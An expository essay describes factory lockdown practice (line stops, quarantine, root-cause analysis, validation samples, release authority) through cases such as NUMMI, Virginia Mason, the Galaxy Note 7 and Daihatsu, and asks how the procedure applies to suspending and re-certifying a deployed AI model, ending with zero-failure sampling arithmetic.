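# The factory lockdown as a model for suspending and re-certifying a deployed AI system

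## How a factory lockdown works

A factory lockdown is the procedure a manufacturer follows when a process starts making bad parts. Staff stop the process, set aside everything it may have spoiled, look for the cause, fix it and make a trial batch. If the batch measures within the written limits, an authorized person restarts production. Companies that run AI systems face a similar problem when a model already in public use begins to misbehave. They have to decide whether to withdraw it, what to do about the output it has already produced, and what evidence would justify putting it back. The question is whether the factory procedure can govern those decisions, and at which steps a trained model differs too much from a machine tool for the comparison to hold.

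People on shop floors speak of a "lockdown event", but no standard appears to define the term. The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Lexicon Terms*, a glossary of terms associated with Toyota's methods, has no entry for it. The nearest entries are automatic line stop, andon, fixed-position stop system and jidoka. The usual industry terms are line stop, quality hold and containment, each of which covers only part of the cycle. A line stop halts the process. A quality hold formally bars anyone from using or shipping something until a named person or body releases it. Containment keeps suspect output from reaching anyone, or from doing further harm, while the search for the cause continues. A lockdown is the whole sequence, from the stop to the lifting of the hold.

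### Jidoka and the andon cord

The idea came from weaving. In the 1890s Sakichi Toyoda, the founder of the Toyota group, built a power loom with a device that stopped it when the weft, the crosswise thread, broke or ran out. Toyota's *The Birth of Jidoka* explains that a loom that keeps running after a break feeds lengthwise threads into the cloth with nothing across them, which damages the fabric. The device prevented this damage and let one operator run several looms, because nobody had to watch each one for a broken thread.

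Toyota calls the principle jidoka and translates it loosely as "automation with a human touch". Either the machine detects an abnormality and stops, or a worker notices one and pulls a stop cord. Stopping is meant to keep defective products from moving down the line and to make the abnormality visible, so that someone can keep it from happening again.

The andon (Japanese for "lamp") is the signal that goes with the stop. It is typically an overhead board with a number for each workstation that lights up when a sensor trips or an operator calls. Toyota probably installed its first in the 1950s, on an engine machining line, and it seems to have used a button rather than a cord, according to Lean Blog's *Where Was Toyota’s First Andon Cord?* (2026). A 1931 book on Ford's River Rouge works describes workers stopping the conveyor by pulling an overhead cord, which also lit a numbered lamp in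 a control room. If the stoppage lasted more than two minutes, a mechanic set out, and the control-room operator recorded where it had happened and how long it lasted. Toyota executives studied River Rouge in 1950, but nobody has shown that they took the cord from there.

When a worker on a Toyota assembly line pulls the rope to report a problem, a numbered lamp calls the supervisor and the line runs on to the end of the current job. A 1992 Toyota booklet, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), calls this a "fixed-position stop". The line stops only if the two of them haven't fixed the problem by then. They have roughly 5 to 30 seconds, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can’t Stop the Whole Factory* (2026). A stop halts only one segment of the line, not the whole factory as in popular accounts, because small buffers of work (ten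 minutes' worth at most) keep the next segment supplied. The delay also protects quality, because interrupting every other worker in the middle of a task could itself cause errors such as incorrect assembly, as the Lean Enterprise Institute's *Andon* points out.

So the pull is a request for help with a deadline. This protects the customer because the line stops by default unless someone clears the problem in time, without anyone having to persuade others to stop it.

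### Trigger, stop and quarantine

In this example, a machining cell, a small group of machines that makes one kind of part, bores a 20.00 mm hole in each part. The specification, meaning the written limits that output must meet, allows holes from 19.98 to 20.02 mm. The cell makes 60 parts an hour, and the operator gauges one part every two hours. The part gauged at 10:00 passes, but the one gauged at 12:00 measures 19.97 mm and fails.

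That reading triggers the lockdown. The operator measures again with a second gauge in case the first has drifted, gets the same figure and stops the cell. The operator doesn't let it run on to a fixed position, because no neighbouring machine is halfway through a task that depends on it and every further minute would add another doubtful part. The quality department then puts a hold on the cell and the parts it has made. Anybody can restart a stopped machine by pressing a button, so the hold withdraws permission to restart it.

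A bad part is the most common trigger, but not the only one. Nexteer, which makes steering systems, sets out most of the cycle in its rules for suppliers, the *Supplier Containment Instruction* (2022). The instruction also calls for extra containment when a plant starts up after a long shutdown, when the power has failed, after a significant repair to a tool, or when the workforce has changed. Nexteer expects suppliers to act under these conditions even if no defect has appeared, because defects become more likely.

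Once the cell has stopped, the plant works out how much of its output is in doubt. The suspect window is the period between the last result known to be good and the stop. Here it is two hours long, and at 60 parts an hour it contains 120 parts. Many of them may be sound, but all are suspect because nobody yet knows which. Frequent checks limit this number, since the most parts that one fault can put in doubt is the production rate multiplied by the time between checks. Gauging every 15 minutes would have left 15 suspect parts.

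Finding those parts is harder than counting them. Suppose 70 are in bins beside the cell and the first 50 left on a truck at 11:15. Nexteer requires a supplier in this position to quarantine everything along the supply chain, including stock and goods in transit, and to report within 24 hours what it has contained and when the next good shipment will leave. Each suspect lot carries a label with the date, the part number, the fault and the name of the person responsible. Nexteer recommends keeping the parts in a locked cage. Without a lock, someone who is short of parts on a busy afternoon will take whichever bin is closer, because suspect parts look just like good ones.

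Sorting then narrows the window by finding what Nexteer calls "break points", the places in the run where the fault began and ended. If the 70 parts in the bins are still in the order the cell made them, the inspector can gauge them in sequence. Suppose the holes shrink steadily and the first one below 19.98 mm is part 81, made at about 11:20. Then the last 40 parts are bad, and the 50 on the truck are almost certainly good, because this kind of fault only moves in one direction. An intermittent fault, such as a clamp that slips now and then, would have no such boundary, so someone would have to gauge all 120. For bad parts, Nexteer allows rework that the customer approves, acceptance under agreed criteria, regrading for another use, or scrap. The holes in these 40 are too small, so the parts can be bored to size and inspected again, whereas parts with oversized holes would have to be scrapped.

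The boundary around suspect product has to follow the way the fault spreads, which production times alone do not always show. FSIS (2013), the US government's meat and poultry inspection service, tells plants to divide production into lots so that a bad result in one does not implicate the next. For raw beef, it does not accept a scheduled clean-up as enough to separate lots, because the dangerous strains of E. coli generally arrive with the meat and cleaning the equipment does not fully deal with them. Carrying leftover trimmings from one period into the next also joins the two lots. For the bored holes, the factory has to find out which parts the same tool cut and whether any other cell is cutting with tools in the same condition.

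FSIS also makes plants hold any product it has sampled for adulterants until an acceptable result comes back, which takes at least two days for E. coli in raw beef. The service used to request this, but now requires it because of recalls in which the meat was already on the market when the laboratory reported. The machining cell has no such rule, so bored parts move on between checks. If the factory had held each two-hour batch until the next good reading, it would have had to keep two hours of stock on the floor, but no suspect parts would have been on the truck.

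### Finding the cause

Dealing with the 120 parts does not fix the machine that made them. Quality Magazine's *Root Cause Analysis in a World-Class Manufacturing Operation* (2003) treats controlling bad product and analysing its cause as separate processes, both essential, and warns against confusing them. The order also matters, because people who start by theorising about the cause tend to leave the fault running. At Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, the quality manual by Adetunji, DiGrazia and colleagues (2022), *QAM 12050*, requires staff to put the affected process in a safe condition before they begin a root-cause analysis.

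The same manual separates the direct cause, which immediately produced the problem, from the root cause, the most basic reason, whose removal would reduce the risk of recurrence. The best-known way of getting from one to the other is the "five whys", which Taiichi Ohno, the engineer who built up Toyota's production system, recommended for every problem. One asks why the fault occurred, then why that answer was so, and continues. For the bored hole the questions might run like this:

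1. Why was the hole too small? The cutting edge had worn back, and a worn boring tool cuts a narrower hole.
2. Why was a worn tool still in the machine? The operator had missed a tool change, due after 500 holes.
3. Why did the operator miss it? The counter on the machine showed only 310.
4. Why did the counter read low? It had gone back to zero when the night shift reloaded the machine's program after a power cut.
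5. Why did nobody correct it? The restart instructions have no step for entering the old count.

A plant that stopped investigating at the first answer would fit a new tool and be making good parts within minutes, but it would make bad ones again after the next power cut. Under Nexteer's list of conditions, the power cut was a reason for extra checks that morning, which might have caught the drift before part 81.

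The "five whys" need not number exactly five. Ohno's own example runs from a blown fuse through a dry bearing and a worn pump shaft to a missing strainer that let metal scrap in. Lean Blog's *Even Ohno’s Classic “5 Whys” Example Deserves Another Why* (2026) counts seven links once answers that combine two steps are split, and objects that the chain ends too soon because nobody has asked why the strainer was missing. In another version of the story, a worker had taken the filter to repair a second robot because the stockroom had run out, and it had run out because its reorder level was too low, which a manager can do something about. But if the questions continue long enough, every chain ends at something nobody controls. Tracey Richardson, a former group leader at Toyota's Kentucky plant, suggests stopping when one countermeasure would deal with the cause and every symptom above it.

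A hospital team investigating insulin errors used a more formal test, described in *Enhancing insulin administration safety in inpatient care*. The team asked whether the problem would still occur without the factor, whether it could recur from the same cause after the factor was corrected, and whether a similar situation could arise again. A factor counted as a root cause only if all three answers were no. The worn tool fails the second question, because its replacement will also wear out and the counter will be no more reliable than before. The missing step in the restart instructions comes closer to passing, but the third question is hard to satisfy because an operator could still ignore a correct counter.

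The weakness of the five whys is that they follow a single chain of causes. Two competent teams can start from the same bad part and reach different root causes, without either considering the other's. With the bored hole, at least one other question is worth pursuing: why did the fault go unseen for 40 parts? The checks were two hours apart, and a tool past its limit drifts out of tolerance in less time than that. ASQ's *Eight Disciplines 8D*, a guide from the American quality society, requires the team to explain both why the problem occurred and why it went unnoticed, and to verify each cause rather than settle it by brainstorming.

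The eight disciplines, or 8D, are the car industry's common procedure for handling a fault from start to finish. According to TWI's *What is TOPS 8D?*, Ford introduced them, based on an earlier approach by the consultancy Kepner-Tregoe. After a planning stage (D0), the steps are to form a team (D1), describe the problem in numbers (D2), contain it (D3), find and verify its causes (D4), choose a correction and confirm by trial that it will work (D5), put it in place and check that it has worked (D6), change the wider system to prevent this fault and similar ones from recurring (D7), and thank the team (D8). The five whys are one tool used in D4.

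### Repair, sample and release

To repair the cell, the plant installs a new tool, which restores the holes to size. It changes the control program so that the counter keeps its value through a reload, and adds a step to the restart instructions for the operator to check the counter. The plant also has to inspect its other machines, since any that run the same program have the same flaw. Adetunji and colleagues call this an "extent of condition" evaluation.

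A machine that stops automatically at the limit would be better still. MetalForming (2012), a trade magazine, describes production cells that shut down when a gauge check is due and stay down until the operator completes it. The manufacturer's defect rate fell from a monthly high of 176 parts per million in 2003 to a low of 3 in 2011. Those figures compare a worst month with a best month eight years later, so they don't show how much the automatic shutdown contributed, but with this design operators don't have to remember when a check is due.

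The cell next produces a validation sample, a batch made after the repair and tested to decide whether the hold may be lifted. It runs 30 parts at normal speed, with the usual material and operator, and the inspector measures every one. These parts are also held until the result is in. All of them measure between 19.98 and 20.02 mm. The run uses normal conditions because a slow, careful run by the best machinist would test the machinist's skill rather than the repaired process. Suppliers of new parts must meet the same requirement before full production. They do what Assembly Magazine calls a run-at-rate, a short trial with production materials at full production speed. The customer then checks samples for dimensions and function and signs a warrant.

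Thirty good parts are decent evidence that the new tool cuts to size, though weaker evidence about a rare fault than most people would guess. They are no evidence that the counter is fixed, because a new tool would cut 30 good holes even with the old program still in the machine. To test the counter repair, someone has to reload the program on purpose and check whether the count survives. A validation sample only tests for causes that could produce a defect during the run, and a root cause several steps back from the defect often could not.

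Nexteer therefore recommends that containment continue until the customer has received and used at least three shifts of corrected production, made at normal volume. The bored-hole cell would make 1,440 parts in three eight-hour shifts. Production can run during containment, but under additional inspection. The criteria for leaving must be measurable and specific to the fault, and a supplier that keeps finding defects stays in containment. New products get heightened inspection for at least 90 production days, and a defect in the early runs restarts the count.

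The release authority is the person or body entitled to decide that the criteria are met and lift the hold. In the bored-hole plant, this is the quality engineer rather than the production manager, who is responsible for output and loses 60 parts with every hour of hold. That conflict of interest matters even if the manager is honest. In an interview in Instrumental's *8D Problem Solving*, hardware engineer Sam Bowen recalls telling the operations team at the exercise-bike maker Peloton to stop using a faulty pedal, and waiting a month before they agreed. When Nexteer formally puts a supplier on "controlled shipping", the release authority is outside the supplier. The supplier submits its data and asks to leave, and Nexteer's own quality engineer answers in writing. At the stricter of two levels, a third-party company carries out an additional inspection, normally away from the supplier's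 premises and at the supplier's expense. After a precautionary containment, however, such as one that follows a holiday shutdown, the supplier may release itself against criteria that both sides have approved beforehand.

For a time after the cell restarts, the plant watches it more closely than before. Exponent (2020), an engineering consultancy, warns that shutting down and recovering a line can introduce variations in equipment settings, materials or operators' training, and that some of the resulting faults appear only in the long run. The operator therefore gauges a part every 15 minutes for the first three shifts. If the readings stay steady, the quality engineer ends the extra checks. The plant should review the old two-hour interval before returning to it, because it was part of the reason 40 bad parts went unseen.

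### The parts of a deployed AI system

An AI model such as the one behind a chatbot consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers that determine what the model produces from a given input. Engineers set the weights through training rather than choosing them one by one. A program runs the model on many examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time, so that the output moves closer to what the examples call for. Developers commonly add a phase that uses reward signals, which are scores given to the model's answers by people, by a program that checks the answers or by another model. Training then shifts the weights towards whatever scores well. Because this learned behaviour comes from training rather than from rules someone wrote, engineers cannot trace a fault in it to a line of code.

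Developers can change other parts of the system without any training. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and an engineer can rewrite it in minutes. A safety classifier is a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks some of them. To correct a fault, a developer may edit the prompt, adjust the classifier or retrain the model, and only retraining changes the model's weights.

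An evaluation tests a model's behaviour on a chosen set of inputs. It is the closest equivalent to gauging a sample of parts, although a conversation has no single dimension to measure and a model can give different answers to the same question. When a new version does well enough, developers often release it in a staged rollout, first to a small share of users and then to larger shares if nothing goes wrong. A rollback returns users to an earlier version. It can be quick because the developer normally still has the old weights, which do not wear out, but it cannot retract the answers that the faulty version has already given.

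## What factories and hospitals have learned from stopping work

Car makers have used the lockdown cycle, or large parts of it, for decades, and some hospitals have copied it since 2002. Nearly all the evidence on how well it works is observational. Nobody seems to have randomly assigned some plants to stop their lines and others to keep running. Plants that give workers a stop cord also tend to change their hiring, training and management in the same years. Organisations write up their successes more often than their failures, and many of the writers teach the method for a living. Such evidence can show that a procedure is workable and how it breaks down, but not how many defects it prevented.

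### How often workers stop the line

The best-known count of andon cord pulls comes from Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky. *The triumph of lean production* (Schifferes, 2007), a BBC report, put it at 2,000 a week. The same report, as quoted in Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2* (2007), said that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cords twice a week. But Gemba Academy, a training company, found a figure of 5,000 pulls a day in Toyota's own virtual tour of the Georgetown plant. That would make 25,000 in a five-day week, or two or three for every car built. Neither source explains the difference. One guess is that the higher number includes every call for parts or help and the lower one does not. On either figure, Ford's workers pulled the cord far less often than Toyota's.

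Pulling the cord doesn't always stop the line, and nobody seems to have published how often it does. Lean Blog reports only that most problems get solved before the line reaches its stopping point. The nearest thing to a measurement comes from NUMMI (New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc.), a joint venture of General Motors and Toyota that began building cars in Fremont, California, in 1984. *The ‘Learning Bureaucracy’* (Adler, 1992), which draws on interviews with managers, workers and union officials there, reports an estimate by Gary Convis, the vice president for manufacturing, of about 100 pulls a day on the final assembly line and about 30 minutes of stoppage per shift. With two shifts, that comes to an hour a day, or 36 seconds per pull. The actual stops must have lasted longer on average, because many pulls didn't stop the line. Half an hour is about 6 percent of an eight-hour shift,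 a noticeable loss that the plant could evidently sustain.

NUMMI is also the closest this record comes to a before-and-after comparison, because Toyota ran it in the closed GM-Fremont factory, where about 85 percent of its workers had been employed. When GM-Fremont shut in 1982, more than 700 grievances were outstanding and absenteeism was around 25 percent. The most important rule there had been never to stop the line, according to *Faster, Better, Cheaper in the History of Manufacturing*, and a separate department checked quality afterwards. A NUMMI manager quoted in the left-wing magazine Against the Current (1989) reminded workers that "everything broke loose" when somebody stopped the line in the GM days.

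Under Toyota's management, any NUMMI worker who could not correct a problem immediately had the authority to stop the line, according to a policy reproduced in Lean Blog's *Mutual Trust and Respect* (2026). Within two years, NUMMI was the most productive car assembly plant in the United States, and its main model ranked in the top group for quality. The plant needed 7 percent of its floor space for rework, compared with 12 percent at GM-Fremont.

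The cord doesn't account for all of these results. NUMMI also spent an average of 35 hours with each potential recruit, specified every job down to the second, and built a different car, a Toyota Corolla sold under a Chevrolet name. Adler considers several explanations for the plant's performance and cautions that a single case can neither prove nor disprove a theory.

GM had hoped to learn Toyota's system and use it elsewhere, but the lessons "proved nearly impossible to transfer", according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *RIP NUMMI & Elevator Pitches*. A plant manager brought Toyota's methods to a GM factory in southern California as a last chance to save the plant, but managers resisted and the workers elected union leaders who rejected the system. Labor Notes (2010), a trade-union magazine, recounts this while criticising a radio documentary about NUMMI for ignoring three other unionised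 plants that used a version of Toyota's system, in Michigan, Ontario and Illinois. The criticism is fair, since people study NUMMI because it worked.

Some of GM's other plants did improve. Mark Graban was an engineer at GM's engine plant in Livonia, Michigan, in the mid-1990s. A machining worker there complained to him about wanting to stop the line for quality checks and being told to keep the line running. A new manager who had trained at NUMMI then took the plant from among GM's worst to the top quartile within a few years. But in his Lean Blog post *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026), Graban also found the same phrase in recent reviews by Ford employees. He had read about sixty reviews, and he concedes that anonymous reviews can't establish how a plant operates.

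### What made stopping routine

The cord is the easy part to copy. In their handbook on Toyota's methods, as summarised by Lean Blog, Jeffrey Liker and David Meier advise against installing one until the process is stable and team leaders are free to respond. On an unstable line, calls come faster than anyone can answer them. Liker told Graban that Ford understood this at Dearborn and created team leaders with no station of their own. Ford's finance department then announced that it would compare the plant with a sister plant that built similar trucks without such leaders, and that the role would end unless it proved worthwhile. Liker believes the arrangement would have worked with more time, though he admits he can't prove it. A logistics employee in West Virginia at Hino, a truck maker in Toyota's group, described a similar problem in 2019, saying that team leaders usually could not come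 because they were covering for missing workers.

The other condition is that pulling the cord must not count against the worker who does it, and even NUMMI had trouble with this. Bob Silva, a team leader and union critic of management, told Adler that supervisors had begun to run over and immediately pull the cord again, sometimes without staying to find out what was wrong. Silva suspected that managers were working out who had caused the downtime. The supervisors faced the same conflict of interest that the production manager has over a quality hold, but it played out in a few seconds. Adler's later interviews suggested that the problem had been temporary.

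Convis tracked quality at NUMMI by the gradual fall in pulls and stoppage time. But pulls also fall when workers give up reporting, which probably explains Ford's two a week. Ohno reportedly said that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad. Pulls can also rise for reasons that have little to do with quality. The 1989 critics called the system "management by stress" because managers could speed up the line until the weakest jobs set off the signal, and then concentrate on those. An AI company that counted staff objections to a release would have similar difficulty telling whether a low count meant a safe product or a discouraged workforce.

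A factory that avoids stopping to fix problems may have to stop later anyway. In 2024 Carlos Tavares, then head of the carmaker Stellantis, told analysts that too many of its American vehicles needed repair after assembly. When the backlog grew too large, he said, the company had to "stop the main plant to do the job and clean the mess."

### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, took the idea of stopping the line directly from Toyota. On a visit to Japan, its head of quality, Cathie Furman, watched a worker stop the line and saw colleagues come over to help. She thought a nurse who did the same in a hospital would have been screamed at. In autumn 2002 the hospital introduced the Patient Safety Alert, a call that staff make when they see a patient harmed or at risk. By 2009, anyone who saw a dangerous situation had to stop the work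 and report it at once, according to *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009). Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* gives the fullest history of the alerts, and is sympathetic but frank about what went badly.

In one early case, a nurse about to start a cancer patient's chemotherapy noticed that two required tests were missing. The doctor told her to go ahead. She phoned the chief of cancer services, who confirmed that the tests were necessary, and the doctor then phoned the nurse and abused her for reporting him. The chief called an alert on the doctor, and the hospital took him off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person, and the story spread through the building.

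At first only "significant" events qualified, and staff delayed corrections by arguing about which events were significant. In February 2005 the hospital opened the system to every safety concern and graded the alerts by colour. About 1 percent are red, for serious harm or the threat of it. Another 8 percent are orange, for less severe problems that often involve several departments. The remaining 91 percent are yellow and can be as minor as an out-of-date sandwich. Staff had raised more than 15,000 alerts by about 2010 and reported the 50,000th in September 2014, according to Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases*. If 1 percent of the first 15,000 were red, there were about 150 serious cases in eight years. Before the launch, managers had feared that a hospital makes so many mistakes that "we would never get the line started again". That did not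 happen, presumably because an alert stops one treatment or one practitioner while the rest of the hospital keeps working.

Closing an alert proved harder than raising one. Executives sometimes wanted to close a case before the safety specialist was satisfied. Since January 2007, only the hospital's board has been able to close a red alert. The executive responsible presents the correction to the board's quality committee, which sometimes refuses it and asks for more. The authority to close an alert therefore sits above everyone who has an interest in closing it quickly. But the board has weaker evidence than a factory does. It hears an argument that the error cannot recur, but it has no trial batch to measure, because no hospital would treat thirty patients just to see whether any came to harm. The patient's treatment also does not wait for the board, since doctors may have to resume care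 within minutes, long before anyone has found the cause.

The system's worst failure came in November 2004, two years after it began. Mary McClinton, aged 69, was having a procedure on a brain aneurysm, and the preparation table held three identical steel bowls of clear liquid. One contained dye for the scan and another chlorhexidine, an antiseptic that is highly toxic in a blood vessel. A technician filled a syringe labelled as dye with chlorhexidine. McClinton was injected with it and died nineteen days later. The hospital had recently replaced a brown antiseptic with this colourless one. Such a change in materials ought to prompt extra checks even when nothing has gone wrong. Some people had already wondered whether the table was safe, but none of them had called an alert.

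The hospital responded by putting the antiseptic on a swab stick, so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. The death also persuaded many staff to take the alerts seriously.

It is difficult to say whether the alerts made patients safer overall. The hospital's liability insurance costs fell by 26 percent from 2007 to 2008 and by another 12 percent the year after, while other providers nearby were paying more. But the hospital was also redesigning much of its work and had begun to apologise promptly to injured patients, which can prevent lawsuits. Counts of harm are also hard to interpret. State figures showed Virginia Mason reporting more adverse events over three years than the three other major Seattle hospitals, but a state official attributed this to more conscientious reporting.

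Other hospitals have copied the arrangement, some more carefully than others. PeaceHealth, a group with hospitals in the same state, has trained nearly 100 staff since 2018 to answer such calls, at night if necessary. Graban came across a hospital that sent the calls to an email inbox or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

### A replacement with a different fault

Samsung's Galaxy Note 7 is the standard example of a restart that failed. The phone went on sale on 19 August 2016, and some phones were soon reported to have caught fire. Samsung traced the fires to batteries from one of its suppliers, and on 2 September it offered to exchange every affected phone for one with a battery from a second supplier (Humrick, 2017, *Samsung Reveals Root Cause of Galaxy Note7 Battery Fires*). The replacements also caught fire. By 11 October, 39 days after the exchange began, Samsung had discontinued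 the phone (usbxda, 2017, *Samsung Details Issues with Galaxy Note 7 Batteries*). The affair cost more than $2 billion. About 3 million people had bought the phone, and more than 96 percent of the phones had been returned by January 2017 (Samsung, *Our safety promise*).

The second investigation was far larger than the first could have been in two weeks. About 700 engineers tested more than 200,000 phones and 30,000 separate batteries. MacRumors' *Samsung Reveals Extent of Note7 Battery Fire Investigation* (2017) describes the facility they built to charge and discharge them automatically, which reproduced the fires. The engineers ran phones with the back on and off, with different software, and on fast and ordinary chargers. Batteries tested alone failed about as often as those inside complete phones, which ruled out the rest of the device as the cause, according to Consumerist's *Samsung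 Investigation Reveals New Details About Note7 Battery Failures* (2017). The American firms UL and Exponent also examined the batteries, and Germany's TUV Rheinland examined the supply chain, according to CFJC Today's *Samsung*.

The two batteries had unrelated faults. In the first, from Samsung's affiliate Samsung SDI, the casing was too small for its contents, so the electrodes bent at one corner and short-circuited. In the second, from the Chinese company ATL, a welding defect caused the short circuit, as The Next Web's *Samsung blames Note 7 fires on two battery issues* (2017) explains. Samsung attributed the trouble partly to the rush to replace the original phones, according to MPR News' *Samsung pins blame on batteries for Galaxy Note 7 fires* (2017).

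Samsung correctly diagnosed the fault in the original battery, and the exchange removed that battery. The second battery would have passed a test for bent electrodes, but it needed checking for anything that could start a fire, including causes nobody had yet seen. The same danger arises whenever an AI developer withdraws a model for one fault and replaces it with a version tested mainly for that fault.

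Even in January 2017, some outsiders doubted that Samsung had found the root cause. The Note 7 packed an unusual amount of energy into its battery, and people in the battery industry argued that the fashion for thin phones made such flaws more likely. The bench tests don't settle this, because a battery designed with too little room for error would fail on a bench as readily as in a phone.

### Daihatsu's rigged certification tests

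Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, had to stop work in December 2023 although no part had failed. An independent committee had found irregularities in 174 items across 25 categories of certification test, affecting 64 models and 3 engines, according to Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023). The cars might well have been safe, but nobody could rely on the test evidence. Staff had been manipulating tests since at least 1989, so 34 years of results were suspect.

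Daihatsu halted its factories, and Japan's transport ministry barred it from shipping its 28 current models until each had passed a new check against the vehicle safety law. Just Auto's *Daihatsu allowed to resume shipments of five models* reports that the company promised to run tests with certification officials present. This addressed the failure, which lay with the people reporting the results and not with the equipment. The ministry then lifted the hold in batches. AutoBuzz's *Daihatsu safety scandal* (2024) reported that it cleared five models in January 2024, all vans or other commercial vehicles sold under the Daihatsu, Toyota and Mazda names. The last three current models, including the Daihatsu Rocky, followed in April, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper.

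The ministry finished its checks, which included discontinued models, in June. Three of 45 models failed the standards, and the ministry ordered recall measures for them, according to MarkLines' *Daihatsu's 3 models out of 45 models fail standards*. Daihatsu knew of no accidents connected with the fault. The other 42 models had met the law all along, so the company lost months of sales on cars that were fit to sell, as usually happens in a hold.

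The retests could not check whether Daihatsu would certify its next car honestly. On 30 January the ministry confirmed that three more models complied, and Toyota set 26 February as the date for restarting production. Daihatsu reported its measures against further cheating to the ministry between those two dates, after the ministry had lifted the hold on these models. This order is defensible, because the cars' compliance and the company's conduct were separate questions and officials had watched the tests. But the ministry cleared the cars before anyone could know whether Daihatsu's measures had worked.

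### Root-cause analysis in practice

Critics have attacked the search for a cause more than any other step, and most of their evidence comes from hospitals. In *The problem with ‘5 whys’*, Card (2016) notes that the World Health Organization and England's National Health Service both promote the "five whys" technique, but that its popularity does not come from any evidence that it works.

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes an investigation that followed every step but did not prevent the same error from happening again. A surgeon at a large hospital put the wrong lens into a patient's eye during a cataract operation. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, one brought by an assistant and one by the surgeon, and that the double check had failed. They planned a protocol making the surgeon responsible for choosing the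 lens, a training programme, better paperwork and a poster about double checks. A year later, another surgeon at the same hospital implanted the wrong lens in another patient, this time one the surgeon had chosen.

The investigators had identified the dangerous condition, but those measures all rely on people being more careful, and none keeps a second lens out of the room. Virginia Mason's swab stick, by contrast, works however tired or hurried the staff are. *Rebuilding trust in just culture* summarises research showing that weaker remedies are the norm, with training and reinforcing existing policy the most common outcomes of a root-cause analysis. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals carry out only 45 to 70 percent of the actions their investigations recommend.

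According to the paper, the name "root cause analysis" is part of the problem because it suggests that there is one root cause to find. Timelines, like the five whys, favour a single chain of causes, when several conditions usually had to combine. Deadlines (60 days in Britain and 45 in the United States) also contribute, as does leaving investigations to local staff, who have to go on working with the people they question. These staff may stop at what the paper calls "a cause of mutual convenience", one that embarrasses nobody powerful and requires nothing the organisation can't afford.

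A remedy can also create a new danger, as Samsung's second battery did. Furman gave an example from Virginia Mason. Removing urinary catheters sooner prevents infections, but patients without them get up to go to the bathroom, which is when most falls happen.

Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017) defended root-cause analysis against its critics, insisting that it "is not dead". Peerally and colleagues, though critical of the method, want to improve it by using trained investigators, pooling similar incidents to reveal patterns, and checking afterwards whether the remedies worked. These changes would address poor practice but would do less for rare events with tangled causes. A 2025 review of investigations in mental health care, *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, found that root-cause analysis still dominated the literature, although some of the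 work it covered judged the method unsuited to suicides, where investigators rarely find a root cause.

Hospitals also face what Peerally and colleagues call the problem of many hands, which better investigators would not solve. What needs to change may be under the control of someone outside the hospital, such as the maker of a drug or device. The hospital has no power over that supplier, so it tends to write a remedy for itself instead. A company that builds a service on another developer's AI model is in much the same position. It can rewrite its own instructions to the model but may be unable to retrain it.

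## How much a clean test sample proves

In the bored-hole plant, the quality engineer lifts the hold because 30 parts in a row measured within specification. How much this proves depends on the sample size and on whether the cell's later output will resemble the sample. The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that has passed an evaluation, but the assumptions behind it fit AI models less well.

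### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a process makes each part bad with probability p, independently of the others. Each part is good with probability 1 − p, so n parts are all good with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability shrinks as n grows, so a bad process is less likely to pass by luck when the sample is larger.

To rule out a failure rate of 5 percent with the conventional 95 percent confidence, an inspector needs a sample large enough that a process with that rate would pass no more than 5 percent of the time. Such a process passes n tests in a row with probability 0.95^n, so 0.95^n must be at most 0.05. This means n must be at least log(0.05) / log(0.95), or about 58.4, so the inspector needs 59 clean tests. For a small failure rate p, the number of clean tests needed is about 3/p.

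| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The 95 percent means that a process at or above the stated rate would pass the test at most one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a process that passes is 95 percent likely to be good, since that also depends on how likely it was to be good before the test.

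Manufacturers use the rule in this form. Philips' *External Process Validation and Sampling guideline*, written for suppliers of medical equipment, accepts only pass/fail sampling plans that allow no failures. The supplier has to state the acceptance criteria before the run, because anyone who has seen the results can choose criteria that those results meet. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to a language model's answers to a single prompt. Its version is slightly stricter and would need 368 clean answers, rather than 299, to rule out a 1 percent rate of harm.

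For the 30 bored parts, the rule gives 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 9.5 percent. If each part is counted only as a pass or a fail, 30 passes rule out only defect rates above that figure. A cell that spoiled one hole in twenty would still produce 30 good ones in a row about 21 percent of the time.

### Measuring instead of counting

No engineer would leave it there, because the inspector has 30 diameters and not just 30 ticks. Holes of 20.001 mm and 20.019 mm both pass, but the second is a warning. The usual way to use this information is the capability index, Cpk, which compares the distance from the average part to the nearer limit with the spread of the parts:

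Cpk = min(upper limit − mean, mean − lower limit) / (3 × standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures how far parts typically lie from their mean. Suppose the 30 holes have a mean diameter of 20.002 mm and a standard deviation of 0.004 mm. The upper limit is 0.018 mm from the mean and the lower limit is 0.022 mm from it, so Cpk is 0.018 / 0.012, or 1.5. The nearer limit is 4.5 standard deviations from the mean. If the diameters follow the bell-shaped normal curve, about 3 holes in a million will fall outside the limits.

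Thirty parts give only an estimate of the spread, so the true Cpk could plausibly be as low as 1.16. Even that would mean about 250 bad holes in a million, hundreds of times fewer than 9.5 percent. This lower figure depends on assuming that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the measured range, which is why Philips includes a check for normality. If a clamp slipped once in 500 parts, it would produce bad holes that the curve doesn't account for, and thirty measurements would probably miss them and still give an excellent Cpk.

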